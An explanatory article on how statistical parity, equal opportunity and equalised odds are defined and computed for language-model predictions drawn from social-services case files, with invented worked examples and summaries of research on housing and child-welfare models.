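# Statistical parity and equalised odds as fairness metrics for language-model predictions in social services

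## How does a language model score a person from a case file?

Statistical parity and equalised odds measure whether a predictive system treats groups of people alike, where the members of a group share a protected attribute such as gender or race. A system satisfies statistical parity when it gives a certain prediction to the same share of every group, say 30% of the men and 30% of the women. It satisfies equalised odds when its rates of right and wrong predictions match across the groups. Computer scientists developed such measures for conventional statistical models, which work on tables of data. Researchers now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these models can also make predictions about a person from a caseworker's written notes.

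Social services such as homelessness programmes, child protection and adult care hold many case notes. A model's prediction from these notes may affect who gets a flat or how long an agency stays involved with a family. To compute statistical parity and equalised odds, an analyst needs one prediction per person and that person's recorded outcome, meaning what happened to them according to the agency's data.

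### What a case file holds

A case file mixes form fields with prose. Workers fill in most of the fields at intake, when they first record a person's details. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) uses the records of a nonprofit that seeks out people living on the street. The fields in these records include gender, race, ethnicity, age range, the date the outreach team first saw the person, and whether the contact began with a call to 311 or 911, the American numbers for city services and emergencies. They also cover past services, such as the best housing the person had reached in earlier years.

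Prose makes up most of a case file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) draws on the files of 720 families from a large Canadian child-welfare agency, which contain 52,748 dated notes, about 73 per family. Caseworkers write a note after a visit, a phone call, an email or a talk with a doctor or lawyer. In the files that the researchers examined closely, notes averaged about 250 words, so a typical family's notes would total roughly 18,000 words. Most families also have a Service Plan, which the caseworker and family write together in the first month. It sets long-term objectives (the children should live with parents who can settle a conflict safely) and nearer activities (the father learns to control his anger), and the agency reviews it every six months.

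Researchers have asked models different questions about such files. Lee and colleagues asked how far a client would progress on a four-level scale from living on the street to permanent supportive housing. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked which of two homeless households should get the scarcer and more intensive kind of housing. Moon and colleagues asked whether a note showed progress on an activity in the family's plan. An agency could use the same form of question to predict whether a child will be removed from home, which is a much more serious matter, but the Canadian project asked only about progress.

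### From the file to a prediction

A language model works on text, so someone first has to turn the record's fields into a short description, such as "The client is a woman in her forties. The outreach team met her in 2018. She has stayed in a shelter before." The description includes gender and race unless someone removes them, and removing them from the fields does not remove them from the case notes. Moon and colleagues replaced every name in their notes with a placeholder but could still generally tell from the pronouns which parent a passage was about.

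To deal with the length of the notes, Lee and colleagues had a language model summarise each client's notes and added the summary to the description. They used only notes from before the period whose outcome the model had to predict, since a later note might reveal the outcome, for example by mentioning the client's new flat. A summary leaves out details, and which details it leaves out may differ by group before any prediction is made. In the research behind LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), Sam Rickman took the real notes of 617 adults in social care, swapped the gender, and had models summarise both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often in the summaries about men. Meta's Llama 3, a model of the same generation, showed no such difference.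 Rickman did not test whether the differences in wording changed care decisions, so the study's warning of unequal care is an inference, though a reasonable one where access to care depends on how great a person's needs appear in the records.

The description then goes into a prompt with the question and the permitted answers. Moon and colleagues told their model to summarise a note and then to answer strictly "Yes" or "No" as to whether the summary indicated progress on a named activity. This is zero-shot use, in which the model has had no training on examples of the task and relies on its training on general text. It needs no outcome data to start, which makes it attractive to a small agency. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on the agency's past cases and their recorded outcomes, so that its answers fit that history better. They hold some cases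 back from training as a test set and measure the model's accuracy on those.

A language model can return a label or a probability. Lee and colleagues' models return only a label, one of the four housing levels. A language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, so an analyst with access to those numbers can use the probability of "Yes" instead of the word itself. This probability may not match how often the event occurs, so someone has to check it against past cases. The agency then picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and treats everyone above it as a positive. With only a label, the agency can't adjust the threshold, because any cut-off is inside the model.

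When places are scarce, a ranking often replaces a fixed threshold. If forty units of housing become available, the top forty households on the list count as the positive predictions, and the cutoff may be different next month. Pokharel and colleagues built such a list from questionnaires that homeless households in St. Louis answered between 2021 and 2024. Language models are unreliable at sorting a long list in one go, so the researchers showed the model two households at a time and had it choose one for transitional housing, leaving emergency shelter for the other. They sampled about 40% of all possible pairs, which for 698 families comes to nearly 100,000 choices. The Rank Centrality algorithm then turned these choices into scores, giving a household more credit for being chosen over others with high scores.

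The researchers ran the whole procedure twice for each model on the same questionnaires, and the two lists agreed poorly, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.48 (1 means an identical order and 0 no relation). Whether a household fell above or below the line depended heavily on which run the agency used. Both models were small (seven and eight billion parameters) because the researchers would not send confidential answers to an outside company. When they gave larger models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of household profiles from public data, each model tended to repeat its choice for a given pair over ten runs. The instability may therefore come more from small models or long questionnaires than from language models in general. However, an agency with the same duty of confidentiality could easily end up using a small model.

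### Four rates from one table

Suppose an invented agency has 300 homeless clients, 200 in group A and 100 in group B. A model predicts for each whether they will have housing within a year. A year later the agency looks up what happened and crosses the predictions with the recorded outcomes, in a 2-by-2 table for each group:

| | A: housed | A: not housed | B: housed | B: not housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
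| **Model predicted "housed"** | 60 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| **Model predicted "not housed"** | 20 | 96 | 8 | 72 |
| **Total** | 80 | 120 | 20 | 80 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people housed, by everyone in the group | 80/200 = 40% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Selection rate | people predicted "housed", by everyone in the group | 84/200 = 42% | 20/100 = 20% |
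| True positive rate (TPR) | people housed and predicted so, by people housed | 60/80 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | people not housed but predicted so, by people not housed | 24/120 = 20% | 8/80 = 10% |

The base rate depends only on outcomes, as the agency recorded them, and not on the model. The selection rate depends only on the predictions, so an analyst can compute it before any outcomes are known. The true and false positive rates require both predictions and outcomes. Some researchers report the false negative rate instead of the true positive rate (TPR). The false negative rate is 100% minus the TPR, or the share of people who got housing but whom the model had predicted would not. It is 25% in group A and 40% in group B.

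Changing the threshold moves people between the two rows of the table but not between its columns. If the agency lowers the threshold, some people move from the bottom row to the top, so the selection rate rises, and the TPR and FPR either rise or stay the same. For a model that predicts one of several levels, as in the housing study, the analyst makes a separate table for each level and counts all the other levels as negatives.

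Moon and colleagues' results show how false positive and false negative rates can reveal a problem that accuracy largely hides. They evaluated the model on individual notes, using a human label in place of the recorded outcome. The first author read all 6,031 notes of 100 families and consulted two colleagues at the agency on the doubtful ones. The model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, matched the human label on 80% of notes in the shortest quarter of cases and on 73% in cases of 233 to 387 days. The false negative rate stayed between 13% and 15%, but the false positive rate rose from 27% to 47%. In those longer cases, the model labelled nearly half of the notes that contained no progress as showing progress.

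Some of the model's errors had simple causes. If an activity mentioned "safety" or "support", the model tended to answer yes for any note that touched on either. Because names had been removed, it could not tell which parent had done what the plan required. It also missed relevant notes when recognising them depended on knowing a hospital's acronym or the name of a form. Other cases had no clear answer. One plan called for the agency to engage separated parents with a mediator, but the caseworker ended up mediating between them unwillingly. The agency's own staff could see arguments for and against counting that as progress. Part of the measured error therefore comes from the standard used to judge the model, and better prompting would not remove it.

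The word "positive" does not imply approval here. In the invented agency, a positive may bring help, so a false negative harms the client. Child-welfare agencies across North America already use statistical tools that predate language models to estimate the risk of maltreatment. Families are harmed by false positives from these tools, because a positive tends to bring scrutiny.

### What agencies use language models for now

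Social services mostly use language models for paperwork. The best figures come from Britain. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) invited 151 English authorities to answer a survey in late 2025. Of the 110 that did, 79% reported using some kind of AI in children's services. Among those using AI, 95% used Microsoft's general assistant Copilot and 53% used Magic Notes, a note-writing product for social workers. The University of Birmingham's *AI in local government* (2026), a review of 101 case studies, also found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) adds searching long case histories and identifying gaps in support, and cites a pilot in Swindon in which the time to write up an adult's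 care assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half. Eichler's *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (2026) reports that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, who interviewed 39 social workers, complained that evaluations of these tools put efficiency ahead of what happens to people.

Some of this work feeds into decisions about care. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), care providers use generative AI to draft care plans and assessments, which a member of staff must review. An auditor cannot compute a selection rate or TPR directly from a draft or summary, because it is text rather than a label, and has to compare texts instead, as Rickman did.

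Predicting a person's outcome with a language model is still research in all three projects described above. Lee, Pokharel, Moon and their colleagues worked on stored records, and Moon and colleagues wrote that they had not set out to build a tracker for caseworkers to use. The scores that agencies rely on come from older tools. More than a thousand North American communities, for example, have used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire with a fixed points system, to rank homeless people for housing. It is less clear whether some caseworkers already ask a chatbot for such predictions. Pokharel and colleagues expect pressure to do so, and England's Department for Education said in its call for evidence *AI and other digital technology in children’s social care* (2026) that it had "limited information" on how the technology is used in practice.

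## How are statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds defined and computed?

Statistical parity compares the selection rates of groups, equal opportunity compares their true positive rates (TPR), and equalised odds compares both their TPRs and their false positive rates (FPR). The invented agency's table in the previous section gives all the rates needed to compute these metrics. In the formulas, $A$ is a person's group, $Y$ is the recorded outcome and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction. For $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$, 1 means "housed" and 0 means "not housed". A vertical bar can be read as "among", so $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$ is the share of group $a$ that the model predicts will be housed.

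### Statistical parity

A model satisfies statistical parity if, for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

The usual reference for statistical parity is *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, although Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, credit a 2009 paper by Calders and others. Dwork and colleagues say that the people with a positive prediction should have the same make-up as the whole population. In the invented agency, group B makes up a third of the clients but only 20 of the 104 people predicted "housed", or 19%. Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so the 2011 definition allows a difference up to a set tolerance.

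The formula does not contain $Y$, so an agency can check statistical parity on the day it makes its predictions, without waiting a year to see who got housing. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks adopted the metric. Leaving out $Y$ is also the metric's main weakness, because a model can pass no matter which members of each group it selects, as long as it selects the same proportion of each group. Dwork and colleagues thought statistical parity inadequate as a definition of fairness. In one of their examples, a firm selects the right number of people from a minority but deliberately picks unqualified ones, so that it can later use their failure to justify discrimination.

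### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had a further objection. If base rates differ between groups, even a model that is right about every person fails statistical parity. They proposed to compare only people who have the same outcome. A model satisfies equalised odds if

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0.$$

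With $y=1$ the formula compares true positive rates, and with $y=0$ it compares false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only that the true positive rates be equal. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where $y=1$ is an "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan, whatever their group, and the metric sets no condition for people who would default. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to test ten language models on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States.

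The table below gives all three metrics for the invented agency.

| Metric | Rate compared | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Selection rate | 42% | 20% | 22 points | 0.48 |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 0.80 |
| Equalised odds | TPR | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 0.80 |
| | FPR | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.50 |

The model fails all three criteria. Equalised odds produces two gaps. Analysts report both or, like Xian and colleagues, only the larger, which is 15 points here.

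Equal opportunity depends on which outcome the agency codes as 1. If it codes "not housed" as 1, the metric compares the share of unhoused people in each group whose outcome the model predicted correctly. This is 80% in group A and 90% in group B, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10. Equalised odds does not change, because it covers both outcomes. The choice may be less obvious for a model that predicts a child's removal from home than for a housing programme, because someone has to decide whether errors matter more for children who are removed or for those who are not.

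A model can satisfy all three metrics and still be useless. Hardt and colleagues point out that a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap between groups on any of them. *FairLens* (2026), by Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, reports a similar case from a test of eight models that answer questions about photographs of faces. On questions that no photograph could settle, such as whether a person was a doctor or a nurse, Llama 3.2 Vision gave a definite answer 99.0% of the time. That rate differed between groups by 0.7 points, the smallest gap among the eight models.

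All of these rates also depend on the cut-off. For a model that returns a score, Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as requiring that, among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. The rates are then equal at any cut-off. This stricter condition suits a housing list whose cut-off moves each month with the number of free units, since the gap between groups may be different with twenty units than with forty.

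### Differences and ratios

In the agency's table, the TPR gap is larger than the FPR gap when measured as a difference (15 points against 10), but the FPR gap is larger when measured as a ratio, because group B's FPR is half of group A's. Both forms are common, and each has a customary limit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows the research convention of accepting a difference in selection rates below 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The limit for ratios comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, which requires the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) extends the ratio to many groups by dividing the lowest rate by the highest.

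These limits can give conflicting results when rates are low. Suppose a model predicts removal from home for 4% of the children in one group and 8% in another. The difference of 4 points is well within the convention, but children in the second group are twice as likely to get the prediction. If the analyst instead counts the children predicted to stay at home, the rates are 96% and 92%. The difference is still 4 points, but the ratio is now 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researcher Žliobaitė advised against ratios as harder to interpret, perhaps partly for this reason, and *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of the field, repeats the advice. Whether a low ratio signals a disadvantage also depends on the outcome being predicted. A ratio below 0.8 signals a disadvantage when the model predicts that someone will pass an exam, but when it predicts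 loan default or removal from home, a group is worse off if its ratio is above 1.

Real models show the same conflict between differences and ratios. Khazaie and colleagues found that on healthcare questions the model InternVL3 gave adverse answers about 0.1% of the time for Asian faces and 0.9% for Black faces, a difference of 0.8 points and a ratio of nine. Llama 3.2 Vision gave them for 46.2% of women and 58.0% of men, a difference of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3. Khazaie and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, which seems right, though the ratio of nine is fragile. The test had 171 Asian faces and six questions of this kind, so 0.1% amounts to about one answer, and a second such answer would have roughly halved the ratio.

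Choosing a difference or a ratio can also reverse a ranking of models. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) used published results to rank five face-recognition algorithms by the gap between women and men. Among White faces, one algorithm had true positive rates of 76.67% for women and 86.22% for men, and another had 95.78% and 98.78%. By the difference in these rates, the more accurate algorithm ranked first of the five and the less accurate one ranked last. By the ratio of error rates they swapped places, because women's errors were 3.5 times as frequent as men's with the more accurate algorithm and 1.7 times as frequent with the other. However, the ratio of true positive rates, 0.97 against 0.89, again favours the more accurate algorithm. An analyst who reports a ratio therefore also needs to name the rate.

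### Outcomes with several levels

Lee and colleagues' housing outcome has four levels: staying on the street, another temporary placement such as a hospital, shelter or transitional housing, and permanent supportive housing. No single level counts as "positive", so Lee and colleagues compute a figure for every level. They take $r_c(g)$, the share of group $g$ that the model assigns to level $c$, and compare it with $r_c$, the share of all clients whom it assigns to that level:

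$$d_{SP}(c,g) = \left| r_c(g) - r_c \right|, \qquad r_c(g) = P(\hat{Y}=c \mid A=g).$$

They then summarise a group's deviations over the levels by their mean and maximum. An invented example has 400 men and 100 women.

| Predicted level | Men | Women | Everyone | Gap | Men's deviation | Women's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 40% | 25% | 37% | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Temporary placement | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
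| Shelter | 30% | 45% | 33% | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Permanent housing | 20% | 15% | 19% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Mean** | | | | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| **Maximum** | | | | 15 | 3 | 12 |

The women's deviation is four times the men's at every level, although both describe the same gap. The reason is that men dominate the overall rate. Let $m$ and $w$ be the men's and women's rates at some level and $s$ the women's share of the population. The overall rate is $(1-s)m + sw$, and subtracting it from each group's rate gives

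$$|w - \text{overall}| = (1-s)\,|w-m|, \qquad |m - \text{overall}| = s\,|w-m|.$$

Each group's deviation is thus the gap multiplied by the other group's share. If there are four men for each woman, roughly the proportion among Lee and colleagues' clients, the women's deviation is 80% of the gap and the men's is 20%. The two shares add to one, so the average of the two deviations is half the gap whatever the proportions.

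Lee and colleagues' formulas yield a separate mean and maximum for each group, but their results give only one mean and one maximum per model, and they do not explain how they combined the groups. A reported deviation of 0.10 between men and women would therefore mean a gap of 12.5 points if it was the women's deviation, 20 points if it was the average of the two, and 50 points if it was the men's. With three or more groups, the simple rule no longer applies, but the largest deviation is still at least half the widest gap between groups and at most the whole of it, because the overall rate lies between the lowest and highest group rates.

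Xian and colleagues instead report the largest gap between any two groups at any level, which is 15 points in the example. Dwork and colleagues add up the gaps at all levels and halve the sum, which gives 20 points. This means that 20 of the 100 women would have to receive a different prediction for the two distributions to match. A mean over levels cannot be read this way, and it depends on how finely the agency divides its scale. If the scale had a fifth level that the model never predicted, the women's mean would fall from 8 points to 6.4 even though no one's prediction had changed.

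All of these summaries use absolute values, so they also lose the direction of a gap. They would be the same if the women's and men's rates were swapped at every level. In the example, the model places fewer women than men on the street, which may look favourable, but also fewer in permanent housing, which does not.

For true positive rates, Lee and colleagues use the same construction:

$$d_{EoO}(c,g) = \left| TPR_c(g) - TPR_c \right|, \qquad TPR_c(g) = P(\hat{Y}=c \mid Y=c, A=g).$$

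Here $TPR_c$ without a group is the rate among everyone whose recorded outcome is level $c$. The derivation above still holds, but each group's share is now its share of the people who reached that level, which can vary a lot between levels. Suppose women are 10% of those who reached permanent housing and 50% of those who reached shelter, and the TPR gap between men and women is 20 points at both levels. The women's deviation is then 18 points for permanent housing and 10 points for shelter. The maximum over levels is therefore the deviation for permanent housing, even though the gap is the same at both levels. The average of the men's and women's deviations avoids this problem because it is half the gap, 10 points, at both levels.

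### Which wrong level?

When the outcome has only two levels, comparing groups' TPRs at each level is the same as testing equalised odds. The TPR for "not housed" is the share of unhoused people whom the model predicted to be unhoused, which is 100% minus the FPR. In the invented agency, these rates are 80% and 90%, and the 10-point gap equals the FPR gap. Lee and colleagues call their metric "equality of opportunity", but applied to two levels, it would be stricter than the equal opportunity of Hardt and colleagues, which compares TPRs at only one level.

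With more than two outcome levels, a zero TPR gap is a weaker condition than equalised odds, because a model can be wrong in several ways. For example, among people who actually reached shelter, a model might be right for 60% of the men and 60% of the women, but predict permanent housing for the other men and the street for the other women. The TPR gap is zero, but if the agency gives more help to people with better prospects, these errors favour the men and harm the women.

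Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, set out the distinction with a confusion matrix, a grid whose rows are the recorded levels and whose columns are the predicted levels. Each cell holds the share of people at one recorded level who receive a given prediction, so the true positive rates lie on the diagonal. Equal opportunity in their sense requires the diagonals to match across groups, while equalised odds requires every cell to match:

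$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=j, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=j, A=b) \quad \text{for all levels } j \text{ and } k.$$

Matching the diagonal across groups guarantees that every other cell matches when there are two levels, but not when there are four. Each row adds up to 100%, so its last cell follows from the others. Fixing the diagonal therefore fixes both free cells in a two-level grid, but only four of the twelve in a four-level grid. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) uses the same cell-by-cell definition and calls it the strongest condition that one can place on confusion matrices.

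Whether the diagonal is enough depends on the outcomes. Putzel and Lee accept it for a college that sorts admitted students into ordinary places, scholarships and an honours programme, since all of these are good results. They want the full condition for predictions of how soon someone will reoffend, because predicting three years is a much worse error for a person who reoffends after one year than for a person who reoffends after two. Housing looks more like the reoffending case, because for someone who will reach shelter, a prediction of "street" is further off than a prediction of "permanent housing" and may have quite different consequences.

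Sources disagree on what to call the weaker condition. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, list equal opportunity as a two-level metric that does not generalise, and call the condition on the diagonal "Diagonal Equality". Their term is clearer because equal opportunity originally meant a fair chance for people with an advantaged outcome, whereas the diagonal also includes the people who stayed on the street.

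Grazioso and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of making a separate two-by-two table for each level, because the negatives in each table are people in very different situations, and pooling them can hide gaps. Pooling can also create gaps. Suppose a model wrongly predicts shelter for 50% of people in temporary placements and 10% of people on the street, with the same rates for men and women. If the women without shelter are split evenly between these two situations and 90% of the men without shelter are on the street, the pooled false positive rate is 30% for women and 14% for men. This 16-point gap appears even though the model's error rates are the same for men and women with the same outcome.

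### Why a mean can fall while a maximum rises

The mean gap can fall while the maximum rises, because the mean weights every level equally and the maximum depends only on the level with the largest gap. Suppose the gap between men and women is 12 points at each of four levels, and a new prompt reduces it to 2 points at three levels but raises it to 30 at the fourth. The mean falls from 12 to 9 and the maximum rises from 12 to 30. An agency would want to know which level has the 30-point gap. If it is permanent housing, the new prompt is probably worse despite the better mean. If only a handful of people reached that level, the gap may be due to chance, which inflates both the mean and the maximum in small samples.

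Lee and colleagues' audit contains such a case. They added the feature that best predicted housing, the best placement a client had reached in earlier years, to a zero-shot model's prompt. The mean deviation in true positive rates fell from 0.044 to 0.032, but the maximum rose from 0.125 to 0.155. The two new figures cannot describe the same group, because four deviations with a mean of 0.032 add up to 0.128, so none of them can be as large as 0.155. Most likely the mean is an average over all the groups (men, women and three racial categories) and the maximum comes from the group with the largest deviation. If so, the deviation fell on average across groups, while the rise in the maximum may concern a single level in a single group.

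## When can statistical parity and equalised odds both hold?

If two groups have different base rates, a yes-or-no prediction cannot satisfy both statistical parity and equalised odds exactly unless it carries no information about the outcome. The reason is that a group's selection rate depends on its base rate as well as on the model's errors. Everyone the model selects either has the outcome or does not, so for a group with base rate $p$ and selection rate $q$,

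$$q = p \times TPR + (1-p) \times FPR.$$

Group A in the invented agency has a base rate of 40%, a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 20%. The formula gives 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 20% = 42%, which matches the selection rate in the agency's table.

### Why unequal base rates cause a conflict

Suppose equalised odds holds, so that groups $a$ and $b$ have the same true positive rate $T$ and the same false positive rate $F$. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

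$$q_a - q_b = \left[p_a T + (1-p_a)F\right] - \left[p_b T + (1-p_b)F\right] = (p_a - p_b)(T - F).$$

Statistical parity requires the left side to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or $T = F$. If $T = F$, a person who will not get housing is just as likely to be predicted "housed" as a person who will. People predicted "housed" then get housing at their group's base rate, as they would if the model had picked them at random.

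Bargh and colleagues prove the theorem in this form. It is older than their paper, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits it to Barocas and others. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had already noted a version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it, the groups' overall averages must differ whenever their base rates do. (Their main theorem, like a related one by Chouldechova, concerns a separate conflict between equal error rates and calibration, which requires a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance in every group.)

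The conflict can appear when an agency repairs its model. If the invented agency raised group B's TPR and FPR to match group A's, equalised odds would hold, but the model would select 31% of group B and 42% of group A. The remaining 11-point gap is the 20-point gap in base rates multiplied by 0.55, the difference between the TPR and the FPR.

### Four operating points

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer investigation. Its data cover 6,000 experienced workers, of whom a third repaid on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom a tenth did. The table shows four ways the bank's model could perform, with the figure for experienced workers first.

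| Point | TPR | FPR | Selection rate | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | All three rates |
| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% | TPR and FPR |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% | TPR and selection rate |
| D | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% | FPR and selection rate |

At point A both metrics hold, but the bank could do equally well by choosing applicants by lottery. It selects 1,800 experienced workers, of whom 600 repay, and 600 young workers, of whom 60 repay. Within each group, the repayment rate is the same as among all applicants. At point B the model is informative and satisfies equalised odds, but it selects a larger share of the experienced workers than of the young workers.

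Point C shows that equal opportunity, which ignores false positives, can coexist with statistical parity. The bank selects 70% of the people who would repay in each group. A smaller share of young workers would repay, so to reach the same selection rate among them, the bank has to select more who would not. Of those selected, 78% of the experienced workers repay, but only 23% of the young ones do. The bank selects 26% of the young workers who would not repay, against 10% of the experienced ones, and Bargh and colleagues describe these unequal false positive rates as favouritism towards the young. If the model were predicting a child's removal from home, the same rates would mean that, among families who would have stayed together, those in the group with the lower base rate were two and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

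The selection-rate formula also gives the size of the FPR gap that this combination requires. If both groups have true positive rate $T$ and selection rate $q$, then

$$FPR_b - FPR_a = \frac{(p_a - p_b)(T - q)}{(1-p_a)(1-p_b)}.$$

At point C this is 15.6 points. If the bank found 90% of the people who would repay while still selecting 30% of each group, the figure would be 23.3 points. No higher TPR is possible at that selection rate, because 90% of the experienced workers who would repay already fill all of their group's places.

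At point D, statistical parity holds with equal false positive rates instead. An experienced worker who would repay has a 45% chance of being selected there, compared with 80% for a young worker who would repay.

Bargh and colleagues also explain the theorem with a graph of the TPR against the FPR. Any model with no information lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. For a group with a given base rate, the combinations that give a selection rate of 30% lie on a straight, falling line. Among the young workers, nine people would not repay for each one who would, so raising the TPR by nine points changes the selection rate as much as raising the FPR by one. Their line therefore has a slope of −9, while the experienced workers' line has a slope of −2. Both lines pass through the point (30%, 30%), because selecting 30% of everyone at random gives a TPR and an FPR of 30% whatever the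 base rate. Two straight lines with different slopes cross only once, so this point on the diagonal is the only one where the groups can share a TPR and an FPR and also have a selection rate of 30%.

The two metrics can conflict even when a model treats both groups the same way. Bargh and colleagues consider a model that offers the same combinations of TPR and FPR for both groups as the threshold moves. If the bank picks the same combination for both, it satisfies equalised odds but fails parity. To select 30% of each group, it has to pick a combination with a higher TPR and FPR for the young, which usually means a lower threshold for them. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that the most useful decision rule under a parity constraint generally uses group membership to set thresholds.

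An auditor who has only the predictions cannot distinguish point A from point C, and would object to point B. This matters because Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for a check equivalent to statistical parity when an organisation uses profiling to choose whom to investigate. They recommend comparing base rates before relying on such a check. Even a rough estimate would help, since a parity gap could reflect only a difference in base rates. A gap of zero between groups with very different base rates suggests that the error rates differ or that the model is uninformative.

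### How large do the gaps have to be?

When base rates differ, an agency also needs to know how far from equality its model has to be. The parity gap splits exactly into three parts. The derivation uses a rule for the difference between two products:

$$x_a y_a - x_b y_b = (x_a - x_b)\,\bar{y} + \bar{x}\,(y_a - y_b),$$

where a bar marks the simple average of the two groups' values, whatever the size of the groups. Applying the rule to $p \times TPR$ and to $(1-p) \times FPR$, and adding the results, gives

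$$\Delta q = \Delta p\,(\overline{TPR} - \overline{FPR}) + \bar{p}\,\Delta TPR + (1-\bar{p})\,\Delta FPR.$$

Here $\Delta$ means group $a$'s rate minus group $b$'s, so a gap can be negative. We call the part that contains $\Delta p$ the base-rate term. The calculation for the invented agency is as follows.

| Part of the parity gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate term | 20 × (0.675 − 0.15) | 10.5 |
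| TPR gap | 0.3 × 15 | 4.5 |
| FPR gap | 0.7 × 10 | 7.0 |
| **Parity gap** | | **22.0** |

If both groups had the average TPR and FPR, a parity gap of 10.5 points would remain. The agency cannot determine from this calculation whether the gap is acceptable or what caused it.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, derive a version that weights the TPR and FPR gaps by one group's base rate and uses the other group's TPR and FPR in the base-rate term. Their version splits the agency's 22 points into 10, 6 and 6, or into 11, 3 and 8 if the groups swap roles. The formula above averages these two splits, so it does not depend on which group comes first. Demographers have long used the same idea. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) describes how Kitagawa, in 1955, split the difference between two populations' overall rates into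 a part due to differences in their rates at each age and a part due to differences in their age structures. In the agency's case, people with and without the outcome replace the age groups.

Under exact statistical parity, the left side of the formula is zero, and therefore

$$\bar{p}\,\Delta TPR + (1-\bar{p})\,\Delta FPR = -\Delta p\,(\overline{TPR} - \overline{FPR}).$$

The two weights on the left add to one, so the left side is a weighted average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. An average cannot be larger in magnitude than both of its inputs, so at least one of the gaps must be at least as large in magnitude as the base-rate term. Because of the minus sign, if the model is informative, the group with the lower base rate must have the higher TPR, the higher FPR or both.

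The bank's figures are consistent with this. At point C, the base-rate term is 12.2 points and the FPR gap is 15.6. At point D, the base-rate term is smaller, at 7.6 points, but the TPR gap is 35 because its weight is the average base rate, which is 0.22 here. When few people have the outcome, the TPR has little effect on the selection rate, so reaching parity through the TPR alone takes a large difference between the groups. A model that predicts something as rare as a child's removal from home would be an extreme case.

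The formula also shows when the conflict is mild. If an agency tolerates a certain parity gap, at least one of the TPR and FPR gaps must still be as large as the base-rate term minus that tolerance. For the invented agency, the base-rate term is 10.5 points and the conventional tolerance is 10, so this minimum is half a point. A model with the same average TPR and FPR as the agency's could therefore pass both tests at that tolerance, although the theorem rules out passing both exactly. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the base-rate term would be 18 points, and at least one gap would have to be 8 points or more. The conflict is therefore sharpest for accurate models and for groups with very different base rates.

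When base rates are equal, statistical parity and equalised odds do not conflict, because any model that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies parity. However, a model can satisfy parity and still violate equalised odds. Rivas and Frank construct a case in which half of each group has the outcome. The model selects everyone with the outcome in one group and everyone without it in the other. It selects 50% of each group, but its TPR is 100% in one and 0% in the other.

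### Outcomes with several levels

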